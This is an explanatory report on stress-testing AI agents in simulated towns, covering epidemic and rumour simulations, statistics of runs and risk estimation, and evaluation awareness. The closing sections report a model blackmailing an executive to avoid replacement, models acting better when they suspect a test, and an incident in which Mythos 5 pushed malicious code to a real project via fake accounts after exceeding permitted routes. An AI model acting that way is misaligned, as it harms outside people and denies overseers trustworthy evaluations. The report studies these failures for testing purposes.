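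The article reported that a quarter of hospitalised patients had needed intensive care and that 7 percent of those had died. It also said that more than two million people might end up in hospital, and that infected people without symptoms could spread the disease. The researchers also ran a third version of the first simulation, with an article about type 2 diabetes.

| 14 February | Flu news (mean of 3 runs) | No news (mean of 3 runs) | Diabetes news (1 run) |
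|---|---|---|---|
| Agents at the party, besides Isabella | 1.33 | 7.33 | 7 |
| Conversations in the town | 73.67 | 142.67 | 148 |
| Conversations between agents who had not known each other | 12 | 50 | 55 |
| Minutes per agent in the café, bar, park and shops | 30 | 113 | 98 |
| Agents who knew of the party just before it began | 10.67 | 12.67 | 13 |

The drop in conversations is convincing even with only three pairs of runs, because the ranges are far apart. Runs with flu news had 63 to 83 conversations, and runs without it had 125 to 153. Agents also avoided strangers more than acquaintances, as people tend to do when they fear infection.

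The attendance figures need careful interpretation because Isabella postponed the party in two of the three runs with flu news. Only three agents visited the café during party hours in those two runs combined, which reflects her decision more than the choices of the 24 possible guests. The first run gives a fairer comparison because the party went ahead both with and without the flu news, and 13 agents knew about it each time. Eight guests came when there was no flu news, and one came when there was.

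### The diabetes article

The diabetes run checked whether any frightening article would make agents stay at home. The diabetes article had almost the same wording and the same figures for intensive care, deaths and hospital admissions, but described a non-contagious disease. Agents who read it were as sociable as those who had read nothing, and Isabella planned to use the party to raise awareness of diabetes. Controls like this are good practice because they change the one feature that should affect behaviour while keeping the article alarming. A tester could do the same for a storm by announcing an equally severe one that will miss the city.

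The control leaves some doubts because it covers a single run and the flu prompt contained more than the article. The prompt also included a sentence saying that the news had reminded the agent of a few neighbours who "had seemed unwell lately". This hinted at danger in the town itself, and at least one agent, Ryan Park, later gave the unwell neighbours as a reason for skipping the party. The prompt for agents without news had no such sentence, and Choi and colleagues don't state whether the diabetes prompt did. The flu prompt also asked agents to think about how the news might affect their social interactions, which comes close to suggesting an answer. Testing the flu article and the sentence about neighbours separately would show how much each contributed.

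The agents also read about a flu that none of them could catch, so staying at home or going out made no difference to anyone's health. Some of their precautions would have done little good in a real outbreak. In the first run, for example, three agents helped to set up the party in the afternoon and then stayed away from it in the evening to avoid infection.

The experiment therefore measures a reaction to a warning over a single day. To test how agents handle an epidemic, the designer would have to add infection to the conversations and run the town for weeks. Some agents might go back to the café once they got used to the danger, and others might stay at home long after the last case. Ross Williams and colleagues did part of this in 2023. Their agents were told about their own symptoms and the number of cases, and could decide to isolate. According to Choi and colleagues, this reduced contacts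 and flattened the epidemic curve.

### When a model remembers the disaster

The diabetes control can't rule out that the agents were re-enacting familiar accounts of flu outbreaks, in which people cancel parties. Such recall is a bigger problem when an experimenter names a famous disaster.

In *EconAI*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026) simulated an economy of households and firms with GPT-4o-mini. From March 2020 in the simulated calendar, every agent's prompt included the US declaration of a national emergency over COVID-19. Unemployment rose sharply in early 2020, recovered only partly, and stayed higher through 2021 than in a run without the declaration. The agents had received only the news of the emergency, with no figures about the pandemic. In their written reasoning, they mentioned saving more and finding other sources of income.

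Liu and colleagues conclude that a piece of text is enough to cause a shock across a whole economy. They may be right, but OpenAI released GPT-4o-mini in 2024, and its training data includes accounts of what happened to jobs after March 2020. The agents could have produced this curve by reasoning from their circumstances or by recalling that history, and the paper includes no test to distinguish the two.

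The framework's formulas make recall more plausible. Under them, a pessimistic household spends less but becomes *more* willing to work, which by itself would tend to lower unemployment. Lower spending might eventually reduce the number of jobs, but the sudden jump in unemployment may well have come from the language model's own answers, which its training data about 2020 could have influenced.

An operator would want an agent to apply what people learned from COVID-19, as a real mayor would. But the agent might also remember how one disaster turned out and act on that memory when the present facts are different. It could then pass a test based on COVID-19 and fail in the next epidemic.

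A tester can look for this by changing the facts so that the familiar response becomes the wrong one. These examples are suggestions, not established tests:

| Situation | An agent that follows the facts | An agent that repeats the story |
|---|---|---|
| An invented disease spreads only through well water | Closes the wells and lets people meet | Orders masks and cancels gatherings |
| The government declares an emergency in March and ends it in April | Returns to work and normal spending in the spring | Behaves for two years as if the emergency continued |
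| Flu breaks out, but every resident is already immune | Goes to the party | Stays at home |

The tester should first ask each agent how the disease spreads, because an agent that misunderstood the description would also make the wrong choice. The tester should also remove the names and dates from a real event and ask the model to identify it. If the model succeeds, the disguise has failed, but some recall may remain even if it doesn't, since a model can follow the usual plot of an epidemic without connecting it to a particular year. Inventing a disease reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because the model may also have learned that plot from novels about invented epidemics.

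### Angry posts and false news

Recall also affects one of the better-known experiments on viral content. Piao and colleagues used their AgentSociety platform to simulate the spread of messages about a chained woman in Xuzhou, China, whose case caused widespread outrage in 2022. They ran four versions of the simulation with hundreds of agents. In the first, a few agents received neutral messages to pass on. In the second, some received emotional, one-sided ones. The other two added moderation, and a language model checked messages for inflammatory content. In one of these, the platform suspended accounts that repeatedly shared such content, and in the other it permanently cut the connection between the sender and the recipient.

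The inflammatory messages reached more agents than the neutral ones and provoked stronger emotions. Suspending accounts reduced both effects more than cutting connections did. In interviews, agents said they shared the messages out of sympathy and worry, or a sense of duty to inform others. A model trained on accounts of the public's reaction to the case might produce the same answers, so an invented scandal would be a better test.

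Suspending accounts may also have worked better than cutting single connections because it removed more of the network. When the platform suspends an account with 20 connections, all 20 are lost. A fairer test would remove the same number of connections each way and also count the harmless messages lost. Piao and colleagues show the results as curves and don't report how many times they ran each version, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

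The overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar result from a 2024 simulation of misinformation. Blocking particular influencers and publicly labelling posts for accuracy both worked, especially in networks where a few accounts had most of the connections. Encouraging comments made no significant difference.

In *OASIS*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared simulated spread with the spread of real posts. They took 198 posts that had spread on Twitter, each involving 100 to 700 users, and gave agents the profiles, connections, earlier posts and daily habits of those users. The agents ran on Llama 3 8B, a small model by today's standards. The simulation matched the number of people involved and the breadth of the spread fairly well on average, with an error of around 30 percent. But the chains of users passing a post on were shorter than the real ones. Yang and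 colleagues suspect the cause was their simplified recommendation system, which was good at promoting popular accounts but poor at finding the ordinary users who pass a post on to a new group of people.

They also ran a simulation with a million agents, in which the same well-connected account posted four true news stories and a false version of each. For every topic, more of the later posts resembled the false version than the true one. This is a weak measure of belief because the software matched posts by their words, so a long rebuttal of a false story could count as spreading it.

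The number of agents affected the results too. When the researchers showed agents false posts that already had a dislike, groups of 10,000 followed the crowd by disagreeing more in their comments, but groups of 100 didn't. Testing a rumour in a simulated town of 25 agents may therefore miss behaviour that appears only in much larger groups.

Testers can infer little about how one post will spread from how another did, even with a fixed number of agents. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) reports simulations of four posts among 1,000 agents, with 100 repetitions for each starting condition. Both the final reach and the number of initial sharers needed to set off a large cascade depended strongly on the post and the network. The agents had no memory of their earlier decisions and were instructed to maximise engagement, so they probably shared more readily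 than a cautious assistant would.

### Moltbook, a network of real agents

Since January 2026, researchers have also been able to watch agents outside the laboratory on Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum where officially only AI agents can post. Agents there wrote about their own consciousness, founded a religion around crustaceans and published manifestos against humanity, and screenshots spread worldwide. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) puts the number of active agents at about 185,000, out of 1.5 million registered accounts. The security firm Wiz found that about 17,000 people controlled the registered accounts.

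This makes it hard to know whose behaviour went viral. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to distinguish agents acting alone from those instructed by people, using the timing of their posts. Many Moltbook agents run on a schedule, for example every four hours, so regular gaps between posts suggest an agent acting alone, and irregular gaps suggest a person giving it instructions. Of the 9,838 accounts with enough posts, 15.3 percent were regular, 54.8 percent were irregular and the rest were in between. Li then traced six viral themes to their earliest posts, none of which came from a clearly regular account.

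The method is clever but not conclusive. Li checked it against a 44-hour shutdown, after which every agent needed a new login. Irregular accounts made up 87.7 percent of those that posted in the first six hours, which fits the idea that their owners had stepped in. But Li also reports an unusually high share of regular accounts over the first few days, and says this is because they needed no manual help to return. The two explanations contradict each other. The safest conclusion is that nobody has shown that a viral theme on Moltbook started without a person behind it.

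The themes also spread mostly through new top-level posts, which made up 91 percent of the relevant messages on average, while replies made up 9 percent. When one agent commented on another's post, the second commented on a post by the first in about 1 percent of cases, compared with 20 to 30 percent in typical human networks. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) raises the possibility that the activity superficially imitates social media without sustained exchange. Some of the activity was manipulation, since four accounts wrote about a third of all comments, almost entirely on one day.

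*Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations* (Yee and Koh, 2026) identified 10,323 cascades in three weeks of Moltbook data. Most were small and a few were huge. Yee and Koh estimate that cascades ten times as large are about 37 times as rare, so someone who watches only a few dozen is likely to miss the largest, which matter most. However, they counted any group of posts that share a phrase of two to five words as a cascade, and two agents can use the same phrase without having read each other's posts.

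The effect of repetition is also unclear. Yee and Koh conclude that each further exposure to a phrase adds less to the chance that an agent will adopt it. But their formula, taken at face value, gives a chance of about 1 percent after one exposure, 3 percent after five and 9 percent after ten, so the rise accelerates. Their second model implies that every further exposure lowers the rate of adoption by 47 percent. This evidence doesn't justify building either pattern into a simulated town.

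### Comparing simulated and observed spread

Simulations have been best at reproducing broad patterns. The OASIS simulation roughly reproduced how many people real posts reached. On Moltbook, attention is very unevenly distributed, as it is on human platforms, and the imbalance may be even greater. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites a finding that the top tenth of Moltbook posts received 96.64 percent of all upvotes.

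The size of an effect is much harder to get right than its direction. *Simulating and Experimenting with Social Media Mobilization Using LLM Agents* (2025) describes a simulation of messages that urge people to vote. Messages about friends worked better than plain information, as they had in a large experiment on Facebook, but the simulated effects were about ten times too big. A tester who relied on such agents might greatly overestimate how many people would leave a flooded district after a single appeal from the mayor.

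Simulations can even get the direction of an effect wrong. Human experiments suggest that a new behaviour spreads further when people's contacts also know one another, because they hear about it from several friends. *Bias Cascade* (2026) repeated this comparison with 16 agents and found the expected difference in 25 percent of runs and the opposite in 40 percent. Yang and colleagues found another reversal when they gave comments on a simulated Reddit a single initial dislike. Agents tended to follow the dislike, whereas people in the original human experiment tended to correct an unfair one with extra likes. In a simulated emergency, one early dislike could therefore bury an accurate warning.

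Spread was shallow among both the OASIS agents and the Moltbook agents. The cause may be the agents, which seem more inclined to respond to a feed than to carry on a conversation, or it may be the feeds themselves. On Moltbook, 86 percent of first contacts between agents came through new posts in the feed. A tester could separate the two possible causes by having the same agents spread the same rumour through a feed in one run and through private conversations in another.

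Shallow spread is an error if the residents represent the people of a city, because Twitter is then the better comparison and the simulation needs deeper chains. It may be realistic if they represent other companies' agents, since Moltbook is then the closer comparison, although its human operators make it an imperfect guide.

Diseases and rumours can also interact. In the worked example, fear of flu cut conversations from 11.4 to 5.9 a day and brought R down from 1.37 to 0.71. A false report that the flu was over could bring conversations back up and restart the epidemic. A tester could check whether a mayor can handle the combination by saving a town's state and running it forward four times, with the disease alone, the false report alone, both, and neither. The mayor would need a way to find out what residents believe and reach them with a correction before their next conversation.

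## How many runs are needed and how to turn failures into a risk estimate

If an AI mayor contains an epidemic in one saved town, the tester has one result, no matter how many residents the town has. To estimate how often the mayor would succeed, the tester needs many results and has to decide what counts as a single result.

### What counts as one observation

In *Emergence World*, the ten agents of the Gemini town committed 683 crimes. One punch can provoke another, and a burnt home can start a feud that lasts for days, so the crimes are not independent. If the first quarrel had ended differently, hundreds of later crimes might never have happened. The 683 crimes therefore count as one observation when estimating how often a town like this turns violent, and Akkil and colleagues published one representative run per town.

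Statisticians measure this dependence with the intraclass correlation, ρ. It is 0 if agents in the same run are no more alike than agents from different runs, and 1 if they are identical. With m agents in a run, dependence multiplies the variance of their average by

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

which is called the design effect. If ρ is 0.1, ten agents have a design effect of 1.9 and are worth about five independent ones. Making the town bigger hardly helps, because at the same ρ a thousand agents are worth fewer than ten.

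In *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026) gave groups of eight copies of one model private briefs about how to divide a budget. Some groups then talked for 30 rounds and others didn't. Before and after, all the copies answered a ten-item personality questionnaire unrelated to the budget. The answers of copies that had talked shifted more, by about 0.18 points per trait.

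The title attributes the shift to social interaction, but copies that spent the same number of turns writing alone shifted almost as much, and the remaining difference could be chance. A shift also doesn't establish dependence, since copies could all change in the same way without influencing one another. The estimates of ρ, which are more direct evidence, ranged from −0.08 to 0.13, so at worst the eight agents gave about as much information as four independent ones. Dependence is probably stronger for crimes, because agents retaliate.

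Zheng and colleagues recommend calculating uncertainty from whole runs. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) does this for a simulated technology forum. It uses 30 runs of 30 days each, identical except for the random seed, and calculates confidence intervals from the differences between runs.

### What a clean record allows

Suppose five towns run to the end and none collapses. If p is the chance that a town collapses, the chance that n independent runs all stay clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5 percent:

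p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For five runs, p is about 0.45, which means that even if 45 percent of such towns collapsed, a tester would still see no collapses in five runs about one time in twenty.

| Clean runs | Upper limit on the collapse rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

For more than about 30 runs, 3/n is a good approximation. These limits are one-sided. Software that reports a two-sided 95 percent interval gives an upper end of 52 percent for five clean runs, so a report should state which kind it uses. The number of runs needed also depends on the confidence level. *CORE-RL* (2026), which tests programs trained by trial and error, needs only 45 clean runs for a limit of 5 percent because it uses 90 percent confidence.

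The usual textbook interval, the observed rate plus or minus about two standard errors, fails when no run collapses, because the estimated standard error is zero and the interval runs from 0 to 0. Bootstrapping, which resamples the observed runs, also fails because every resampled run is clean. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against both methods for small evaluations and recommends Bayesian intervals or standard methods suited to small samples.

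If one run ends in collapse, a tester needs 46 runs instead of 29 to keep the upper limit on the collapse rate at 10 percent. One collapse in a single run shows only that the rate is at least 5 percent, with 95 percent confidence.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a series of trials without failures should shift the odds between two possible failure rates. The shift is smaller when both rates are lower. If the rates are 1 percent and 0.5 percent, 520 trials without a failure reduce the odds in favour of the higher rate to about 7 percent of their earlier value. If the rates are 0.1 percent and 0.05 percent, the same result reduces those odds only to 77 percent of their earlier value.

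These calculations assume independent trials that resemble the situations the agent will meet in use. If a tester runs the same warehouse fire on the same map 299 times without a failure, the 1 percent limit applies only to that fire on that map. Repeating one design also can't show how much the result depends on that design. Ye and colleagues ran each version of a prompt 30 times and found that changing the layout shifted cooperation by up to 76 percentage points. Running a single layout 300 times would have measured cooperation under that layout more precisely but missed this effect.

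### Comparing two agents

Repeated runs of the same agent can differ a good deal. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran six combinations of a model and its supporting software on 500 programming tasks, ten times at each of two settings. The best and worst of ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. In one setting, the model always chose the most likely next word, which was meant to remove randomness, but small differences in how computers round numbers and group requests still led to different results.

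In one case, two runs were identical for the first 93 tokens (word fragments). Then one continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". In the first run, the agent put its code in the wrong place and failed, while in the second it solved the task. In a simulated town, a similarly small early difference could affect whether the mayor reads the district report before the fire spreads.

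If σ is the standard deviation between identical runs and Δ the true difference between two agents, a tester needs roughly

n = 16σ² / Δ²

runs of each agent for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. In the study by Bjarnason and colleagues, the median σ was 1.5 points, so detecting a difference of 2 points takes 9 runs and detecting 1 point takes 36. But each of their scores averages 500 tasks, which removes much of the randomness. A town that either survives or collapses has no such averaging. A similar formula gives about 20 runs per agent to distinguish failure rates of 60 and 20 percent, and about 290 to distinguish 30 from 20 percent.

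The number of runs needed depends heavily on the task. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) calculates that detecting a 1.2-point gap between two methods for improving agents takes 33 runs per method on one benchmark and 181 on another. A tester should therefore estimate σ from a small pilot, perhaps ten runs of one agent, before choosing a number.

A few runs can easily give the wrong ranking. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) had coding agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, and ran each of six combinations of agent and model 52 times. The results of a typical combination varied more from run to run than the six averages differed from one another. Comparisons based on three runs put the weaker combination ahead 28 to 44 percent of the time. Settling the differences between agents would have taken roughly 39 to 113 runs of each.

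### What matched seeds buy

Pairing runs by seed can reduce the number of runs needed. It works when a seed that is easy for one agent is also easy for the other, as *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) shows in a simulated economy. If the two agents' scores have equal variance and a correlation of r across seeds, the number of pairs needed is (1 − r) times the number of unpaired runs each agent would need. At r = 0.75, 9 pairs give the same precision as 36 unpaired runs of each agent. Pairing doesn't help at r = 0, and it makes the comparison less precise when r is negative.

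The correlation tends to weaken as a run goes on. Two mayors make different decisions, and after a year their cities may have little in common except the terrain. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (2026) argues that letting an added shock shift the later random draws is worse than adding noise, because the two runs then differ in events that the shock could not have caused.

With few pairs, the p-value can't be very small. Suppose a tester compares two agents on nine seeds and there is no real difference between them. Each pair is then equally likely to favour either agent, which gives 2⁹ = 512 equally likely patterns. The most extreme result is that all nine pairs favour the same agent, and this can happen in two ways. The smallest possible two-sided p-value is therefore

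2 / 2⁹ ≈ 0.004,

however large the differences are. In the Pokhara study, which had nine matched seeds, replacing the model gave this minimum for an outcome that changed by 5.8 percent and for one that changed by 110 percent. A p-value at the floor shows that every pair agreed, but not by how much.

The smallest possible p-value with six pairs is 0.031, and five pairs can't reach 0.05. This limit is more serious when a study tests several outcomes. Regmi and colleagues compared eight outcomes with and without memory on six seeds. The simplest correction for eight tests requires a p-value below 0.00625, which six pairs can't produce even if removing memory had a huge effect in every pair.

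Pairs are less informative when the outcome is only failure or success, because only pairs with different results help to rank the agents. Suppose that in 40 matched fires both agents fail 8 times, both succeed 26 times, only agent A fails 5 times and only agent B fails once. The comparison then depends on six pairs, and if the agents were equally reliable, a split at least this uneven would still occur about 22 percent of the time.

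### Choosing the horizon and fixing the rules

Each run should simulate enough time to cover the shock, the agent's response and the slowest harm the tester wants to measure. In Pokhara, two weeks was too short for residents' wealth ranking to change much. A test of how a flood affects jobs might need a year, while a few days may be enough to test an evacuation.

Longer runs also cost more, so a fixed budget allows fewer of them. Whether short runs can replace them depends on how the risk changes over time. Suppose 29 clean runs of 15 days put an upper limit of 10 percent on the collapse rate. If the risk is the same in every 15-day period, the limit for 60 days is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 percent. But if debts or grudges build up, the risk could be much higher in the second month, and no number of 15-day runs would reveal it. A sensible compromise is to make many short runs and extend a few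 chosen at random.

The tester should write down the number of runs, the horizon, the main measure and the rules for excluding runs before looking at any results. Otherwise, the tester may be tempted to keep adding runs until the results look good. Suppose a tester plans 29 runs but extends to 46 if exactly one collapses, hoping the rest stay clean. If the true collapse rate is 10 percent, the tester would wrongly report an upper limit of 10 percent or lower about 7 percent of the time, instead of the intended 5 percent. Extensions are fine if the plan allows for them. *ERRAND* (2026), a study of how agents maintain their memories, set its seeds in advance and authorised an increase from eight to eleven for one comparison.

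Plans can also fail for practical reasons. Regmi and colleagues planned 30 seeds per condition, with 15 as a fallback, but ended up with nine after they switched to running the model on their own computers. They disclosed the change. They also excluded a completed run because it had 56 tourist arrivals and their advance rule required at least 56.5. Following the rule meant that nobody could choose which runs to drop after seeing how they affected the conclusion.

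Testers also need a rule for counting runs that crash. If 4 of 20 runs crash and 2 of the remaining 16 end in failure, the failure rate is 12.5 percent without the crashes and 30 percent if they count as failures. Dropping crashed runs is safe only if the agent had nothing to do with the crash. An agent may cause a crash, for example, by overloading the software with messages during a simulated fire.

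Runs in which an agent breaks the rules should be reported separately. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka found that 10 of their 312 runs broke the task's data rules, including the seven with the highest scores. Similarly, the mayor with the best fire record in a simulated town might be one that took money from the hospital.

### From a failure rate to a risk

A tester who has run enough fires knows how often the agent fails *when there is a fire*. An operator wants to know how often it will fail in use, which also depends on how often fires happen. If qᵢ is the share of days with situation i and fᵢ the agent's failure rate in that situation, the overall failure rate per day is

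q₁f₁ + q₂f₂ + q₃f₃ + …

Suppose a fire breaks out on one day in a thousand and the agent mishandles 30 percent of fires. The risk from fires is 0.001 × 0.3 = 0.0003 per day, or 3 failures in 10,000 days. Over a year, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.9997³⁶⁵, about 10 percent. With the same simulation results, that chance rises to about 67 percent if fires are ten times as common and falls to about 1 percent if they are a tenth as common.

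The other situations belong in the sum as well, including ordinary days. These numbers are invented:

| Situation | Share of days | Failure rate | Failures per 10,000 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire | 0.1% | 30% | 3 |
| Late delivery | 5% | 1% | 5 |
| Ordinary day | 94.9% | 0.01% | about 1 |

Late deliveries cause more failures than fires here. The situations must not overlap, so a fire on the day of a late delivery needs its own row. If some failures are much worse than others, the tester can multiply each row by its average loss per failure. The last row, for ordinary days, is the hardest to check, because it takes about 30,000 days without a failure to show that the failure rate is below 0.01 percent.

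The real-world frequency of an event is often much less certain than the agent's failure rate in simulations of it. If the agent failed in 6 of 20 simulated fires, the 95 percent interval for its failure rate is 12 to 54 percent. If the operator's records contain one fire in 1,000 days, the 95 percent interval for the frequency of fires runs from about one in 40,000 days to one in 180. Running more simulated fires would narrow only the first interval, so pooling records from many similar warehouses would improve the risk estimate more.

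Ahmed and Khalil (2026) had the same difficulty in *Memphis*, with a simulated task based on a model's real attempt to manage two workers in Cairo. Technicians had missed a promised time in three of five real cases. Ahmed and Khalil estimate that measuring the rate to within 10 percentage points, with 90 percent confidence, would take about 65 cases.

The agent may also change how often disasters occur. Warehouse records show how often fires start under human management. An agent that postpones electrical repairs could respond well to every fire the testers inject and still cause more fires than the people it replaced.

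The mix of fires matters for the same reason. If the agent fails in 10 percent of small fires and 80 percent of large ones, and one real fire in ten is large, it fails in 17 percent of real fires. A designer who makes half the simulated fires large will measure a failure rate of 45 percent.

A harsh world can reveal failures and rank agents on a given shock without these frequencies, but ranking agents overall or estimating an operator's risk requires them. Suppose agent A fails in 30 percent of fires and 1 percent of late deliveries, while agent B fails in 10 percent of fires and 3 percent of late deliveries. B looks better in a world full of fires. At the frequencies in the table, however, these two situations cause 8 failures per 10,000 days for A and 16 for B.

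### Testing rare events more often

Importance sampling makes a rare event common in the test, then corrects the estimate for the change. If a situation x has probability p(x) in use and q(x) in the test, each failure in that situation counts as p(x)/q(x) failures. Suppose a tester starts each simulated day from a saved city and adds a fire half the time. A thousand days then contain about 500 fires, instead of about one without the added fires, and a 30 percent failure rate gives 150 failures. Fires are 500 times as common in the test as in use, so each failure counts as 1/500 of a failure. The estimate is (150/500)/1,000 = 0.0003 failures per day, as before.

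The correction can't account for dangerous situations that the test hardly ever includes. If the agent fails mainly when two fires start at once and the designer never schedules two, the estimate will be too low, and the designer won't be able to tell from the results. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes an extreme case in which a search for inputs that trigger very rare outputs often finds none and the estimate falls to zero. The method also requires the exact probability of each input. A designer knows how often the software starts a fire but rarely how often the same fire would start in a real city.

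Long runs cause another problem, because the corrections for each month are multiplied together. Suppose a city has a 2 percent chance of a shock each month in real use, and the tester raises it to 20 percent for 60 months. A typical test run then has 12 shocks, whereas a typical real five-year period has about one. In the risk estimate, a test run with one shock counts roughly 900 billion times as much as a run with 12, but only about one run in 43,000 has exactly one. A test of a thousand runs would probably include none of these, so its estimate would be almost worthless. It is safer to inject one shock per run, measure the failure rate for each kind of shock and combine the rates with the sum above.

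Agents also fail on rare occasions even without a shock, because a model's choice of words is partly random. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) adjust a copy of the model so that it produces the rare failure more often. They then weight each output by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy, so that outputs the copy favours count for less. In their simplest tests, this was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling for the rarest events, which had probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion.

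The tests used two small models, the larger with about 2.6 billion parameters, and short outputs, which are much easier to handle than an agent's long runs. If the copy's probabilities are off by 1 percent per token in the same direction, the weight is off by a factor of about 21,000 after 1,000 tokens. The method also requires access to the model's internal parameters, which most companies that rent a model don't have.

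*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that samples only from the original model, without an altered copy. It uses the model's internal activity to identify unfinished outputs that seem to be heading for the rare event, and repeatedly shifts effort towards them. In a simulated city, the number of burning blocks might work instead. When a fire spreads past ten blocks, the tester could save the city and the agent's memory, continue from there ten times, and give each continuation a tenth of the original weight. The ten continuations share everything that happened before the save, so the tester still has to calculate the uncertainty from the number of original runs.

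## Whether agents behave as if the simulated world were real

All of these calculations assume that an agent handles a simulated fire as it would handle a real one. The assumption fails if the agent recognises that it is probably in a test and acts differently as a result. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. ("Recognise" and "suspect" are shorthand here, like "intend" in Smallville.)

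Evaluation awareness can distort a stress test in either direction. An agent that suspects someone is checking its conduct may behave better than it would in deployment, which makes it look safer than it is. An agent that takes the town for a game may burn down the town hall because it believes nobody will be hurt, and the test makes it look more dangerous than it is. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) calls the suspicion that the surroundings are unreal "simulation awareness" and measures it separately. An agent can have both suspicions in the same run, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel out.

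In a 2025 experiment by Aengus Lynch and colleagues, Claude Opus 4 worked in a fictional company and had the chance to blackmail an executive who planned to replace it. It did so in 55.1 percent of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5 percent of those in which it wrote that it was in a test. This doesn't prove that suspecting a test made the model hold back, because something else in a run could have influenced both what it wrote and whether it blackmailed the executive.

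### Measuring evaluation awareness

Researchers can search a model's chain of thought, the text it writes before acting, for unprompted remarks about being tested. They can also ask the model whether it is being tested, or look for patterns in its internal activity that tend to accompany such remarks.

In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked them directly how likely each was to be a test. Given one of each, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more likely to be a test about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people and 50 percent for guessing.

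The methods can produce very different results for the same model. In 100 simulated scenarios, Järviniemi and colleagues found that Claude Mythos 5 mentioned a possible test of its conduct in only 2 percent of runs. When they asked it afterwards what the task was for, 45 percent of its answers identified such a test. The question may have prompted the idea, or the model may have already suspected a test without writing it down. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 doesn't always put its evaluation awareness into words.

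Internal signals are meant to reveal when a model suspects a test without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, reports that these signals indicated suspicion of testing in about 29 percent of transcripts from the main set of behavioural tests. The model voiced such suspicion about 30 percent more often than Claude Opus 4.6, but mostly because it refused more often and phrased its refusals differently.

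Researchers can also alter a model's internal signals and see whether its behaviour changes. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, was much better than its predecessors at recognising tests, so it was unclear how much of its good behaviour depended on knowing it was being tested. When Anthropic suppressed the internal activity linked to that recognition, misbehaviour increased in some tests. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, although suppressing internal activity can also disturb a model in other ways.

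### Does a disaster look like a test?

Dramatic events, at least extreme ones, probably make a world look more artificial. *Evaluation Awareness* reports that the clearest remarks from Mythos Preview came mainly in the strangest scenarios, such as one where it learned that a misaligned AI had stolen it, and in scenarios designed to look like tests. A warehouse fire is much less strange than that, but a fire, a flood and a riot in one week might be almost as strange.

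Frequent emergencies make it easier for an agent to infer that it is in a test. Suppose an agent starts with a 10 percent suspicion that it is being tested, and emergencies happen on one day in a thousand in real use. By Bayes' rule, a single emergency raises that suspicion to 96 percent if emergencies happen on one day in five in tests, but to only 53 percent if they happen on one day in a hundred. Models don't literally calculate this, but a designer who makes emergencies common to measure responses efficiently also gives the agent a clue. Injecting one shock per run, after a long calm period, gives it less evidence.

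None of the experiments on realism described here involved a fire, flood or epidemic, so the size of this effect in a simulated town is a guess. A tester could measure it by running the same saved city four times, with no disaster, a small fire, a large fire, and three disasters in a week. The tester could then ask a separate copy of the agent whether it thinks the city is real, so that the question doesn't affect the run.

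Real disasters are also rare and dramatic, so a deployed agent might mistake one for a drill. OpenAI found simulation awareness in 0.76 percent of its internal traffic from real use, according to Järviniemi and colleagues. Nobody has reported whether the rate is higher during emergencies. If it is, an agent that becomes careless whenever it suspects a simulation would be less reliable in emergencies, when its operator most needs it.

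### The cyber test of July 2026

An accident in a different kind of test gave researchers unusually good evidence about the excuse that it was only a game. In late July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested seven models on finding a protected piece of data in a simulated computer network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute gave the models access to the live internet and turned off some safety filters to learn the most they could do.

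In 10 of the 122 runs, models took 19 actions against real people or organisations that had nothing to do with the test. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst run, after failing to solve the task by permitted means, it submitted malicious code to an unrelated software project and used fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

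XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that some of the tasks were faulty because their instructions prohibited access to the network that the intended solution required. Mythos 5 tried the prohibited route in 7 of 10 such runs. A simulated disaster with no permitted solution could put an agent under the same pressure, which is another reason to check that an informed reference player can survive it.

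The agent had described the people it targeted as "personas". At first, AISI didn't know when the agent had understood that it was acting in the real world, Axios reported in *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). AISI published its investigation in October as *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), and the technical report by Järviniemi and colleagues describes the experiments.

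The researchers replayed the run from the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the code, with simulated tools and no internet. A long-running agent keeps a summary of its earlier work because the full history no longer fits in what the model can read. The researchers removed misleading words such as "persona" from this summary and added as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. In some replays the agent continued for up to 50 turns, and in others it answered questions about what it was about to do.

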